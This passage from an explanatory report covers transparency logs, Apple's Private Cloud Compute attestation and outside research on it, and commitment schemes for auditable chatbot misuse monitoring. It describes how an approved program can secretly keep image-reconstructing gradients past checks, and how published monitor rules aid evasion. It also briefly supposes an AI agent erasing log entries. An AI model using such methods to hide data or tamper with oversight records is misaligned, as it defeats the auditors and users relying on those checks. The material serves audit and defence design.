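The incident also showed that the logs can be incomplete. Browsers require proof that a certificate has been logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and Cloudflare calls their discovery lucky. An attacker who wanted to deceive those programs would have had good reason to avoid the logs, so voluntary logging is better at catching careless authorities than malicious ones.

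### Apple's log of server software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which the company introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The model has to read each request unencrypted, so users need some assurance about what else the server does with it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to provide this:

1. Apple enters a hash of each software release in a public log to which it can only add.
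2. Each server's hardware produces a signed statement of the software it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The user's device checks that this software is in the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
4. The server answers the request and then deletes it.

The log contains software releases, not conversations, so Apple can publish it without exposing users. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only the kinds of records Apple specified in advance can leave them. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address and makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

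The log's completeness depends on devices rejecting unlogged software. To run a special version that spied on users, Apple would have to log it or defeat the checks on the server or the device. But the devices would accept a harmful release if Apple had approved and logged it, so outsiders still have to find the problem.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant updates become available if that is sooner. Outsiders may therefore not see a bad release until it has been handling requests for weeks. Apple can't publish a harmless version in its place, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the log.

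### What researchers can check

In October 2024 Apple gave the public tools for examining PCC. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use them to verify the log, download the software and run a slightly modified server on a Mac. They can also read the source code of some important parts, including the program that filters the records leaving a server. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

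At least one serious flaw came to light this way. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found it in Apple's research environment (Sentry, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, 2026). Apple paid him $150,000, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). The researchers who studied TETRA's ciphers first had to break into a radio, whereas Apple supplied the software and paid for the result. The case doesn't show how much publishing the software mattered compared with the reward.

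Other questions are harder for outsiders to answer:

| Question about PCC | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Has Apple rewritten its log? | Check it themselves |
| What software may the servers run? | Download and test it, sometimes after a delay |
| Does the published source code match that software? | Compare behaviour, but not rebuild the software and compare files |
| Did Apple set up the servers properly? | Rely mainly on auditors |
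| Do the servers keep anything from a request? | Infer the answer from the software |

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examined PCC from the user's side and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with Apple's promise not to keep data. But Apple has published only part of the source code, and researchers can't compile it into files identical to those on the servers.

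The servers also behaved differently from the published code and documents. A device needs a long-lived token to show that it may use PCC, and a one-time token for each request. The source code checks the long-lived token's signature, but the servers still answered when Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros. The researchers could also use the same "one-time" token two to five times. An attacker would still need a valid one-time token, so the immediate harm seems small. However, someone who had read only the code would have been wrong about which checks were active.

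Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls on PCC server setup, which the software log doesn't cover. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only record of the hardware there. Where a compromised component could leak user data, security systems from at least two independent manufacturers must attest to the software. Apple promised to publish all the software, but was still phasing in the full protections during the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the underlying server software so that others could inspect it.

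Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor and left deeper independent verification for later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), noted that it had covered some components only partially, including the transparency log.

### A logged program can still keep a secret

Even a perfect software log shows only which program is running, and someone still has to work out what the program does. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) uses a small model of such a system to demonstrate this. The paper is concerned with an Apple feature that certifies photographs as genuine, which requires PCC to process the unencrypted picture.

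They entered two programs in their log. Both passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept a gradient, the set of numbers that a model would use to learn from the picture. A gradient can amount to a copy. Suppose part of a model computes *y = w·x + b* from the picture's values *x*, and L is the error that training tries to reduce. Then

∂L/∂w_i = x_i · ∂L/∂b

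so dividing one stored number by another gives back the value x_i, unless ∂L/∂b is zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered 64-by-64-pixel pictures almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of stored data. That is also the size of such a colour picture at four bytes per value. The extra work took little time compared with the ordinary processing, so a user probably wouldn't have noticed a delay.

This doesn't show that Apple keeps anything, because the researchers approved both programs themselves and didn't use Apple's servers. On PCC, a program that hid a copy would also have to get it past the restrictions on outgoing records before the server restarted, because a restart makes stored data unreadable. Researchers could find the hidden function in the published software, but they would have to recognise it without the full source code. Husain and Nguyen recommend that outsiders verify what each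 program is allowed to store and send, as well as its identity.

### Does publication help people who want to avoid a monitor?

Publishing how a monitor works helps people evade it, as the extraction of NeuralHash did. Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because the rules for issuing certificates are already public. It mainly guards against certification authorities that break those rules, and PCC's published software is likewise meant to reassure users about Apple. Neither system depends on hiding a detection rule from its users.

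Misuse monitoring does have rules that customers could exploit. PCC may face this conflict later, because Apple included the long-lived token partly so it could act against abuse in the future. If Apple put detection rules in the servers' software, it would have to publish them with the rest of that software.

A company can prove things about its monitoring without publishing the rules, by using a commitment. It combines a record *m* with a long random number *r*, publishes the hash

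c = H(r, m)

and keeps both *m* and *r* secret. It can later show them to an auditor, who checks that they produce *c*. The random number is essential. If the record were only a classifier's cut-off between 0 and 100, in steps of 0.1, anyone could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched. A verdict would be even easier to guess, since it has only two possible values.

Here is how a chatbot company could apply this:

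| Part of the monitoring | What the company publishes | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and cut-off | A commitment before each release | That these are the versions the company committed to at the time |
| Verdicts and reviewers' decisions | One root every hour, covering a commitment for each conversation | That nobody has since changed or removed an entry |
| Random choice of conversations to review | A commitment to a secret number, before a public lottery draw | That the secret number and the draw together determined the choice |
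| Yearly totals | The figures themselves | That they match the entries |

The company should make an entry for every conversation, flagged or not, and publish the roots on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the timing of the entries could reveal which conversations it flagged, much as packet timing can reveal the subject of an encrypted chat. The hourly root would also help if an insider, or an AI agent working on the company's systems, tried to erase an old entry, but not if they changed the record before the company published the root.

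A company may have to delete conversations after a certain period under privacy law or its own rules. It can delete a conversation and its random number but leave the hash in the log, because the hash alone reveals nothing about the conversation. The auditor can't check that entry's contents after the deletion, so the company would need to arrange audits beforehand.

Commitments don't guarantee that the log is complete. The company could give each customer a signed receipt, like the timestamp on a certificate, and the customer could later demand proof that his conversation was in the log. But while a website owner wants to find false certificates in his name, a customer who misuses a chatbot would prefer that his conversation go unrecorded, so he is unlikely to demand the proof.

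An auditor could instead open ordinary accounts, hold test conversations and check whether they appear. If the company left out 1 per cent of conversations at random, 300 tests would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one omission. If it left out only conversations that embarrassed it, the auditor would have to include such conversations in the tests, and the company would have to be unable to tell that they came from an auditor.
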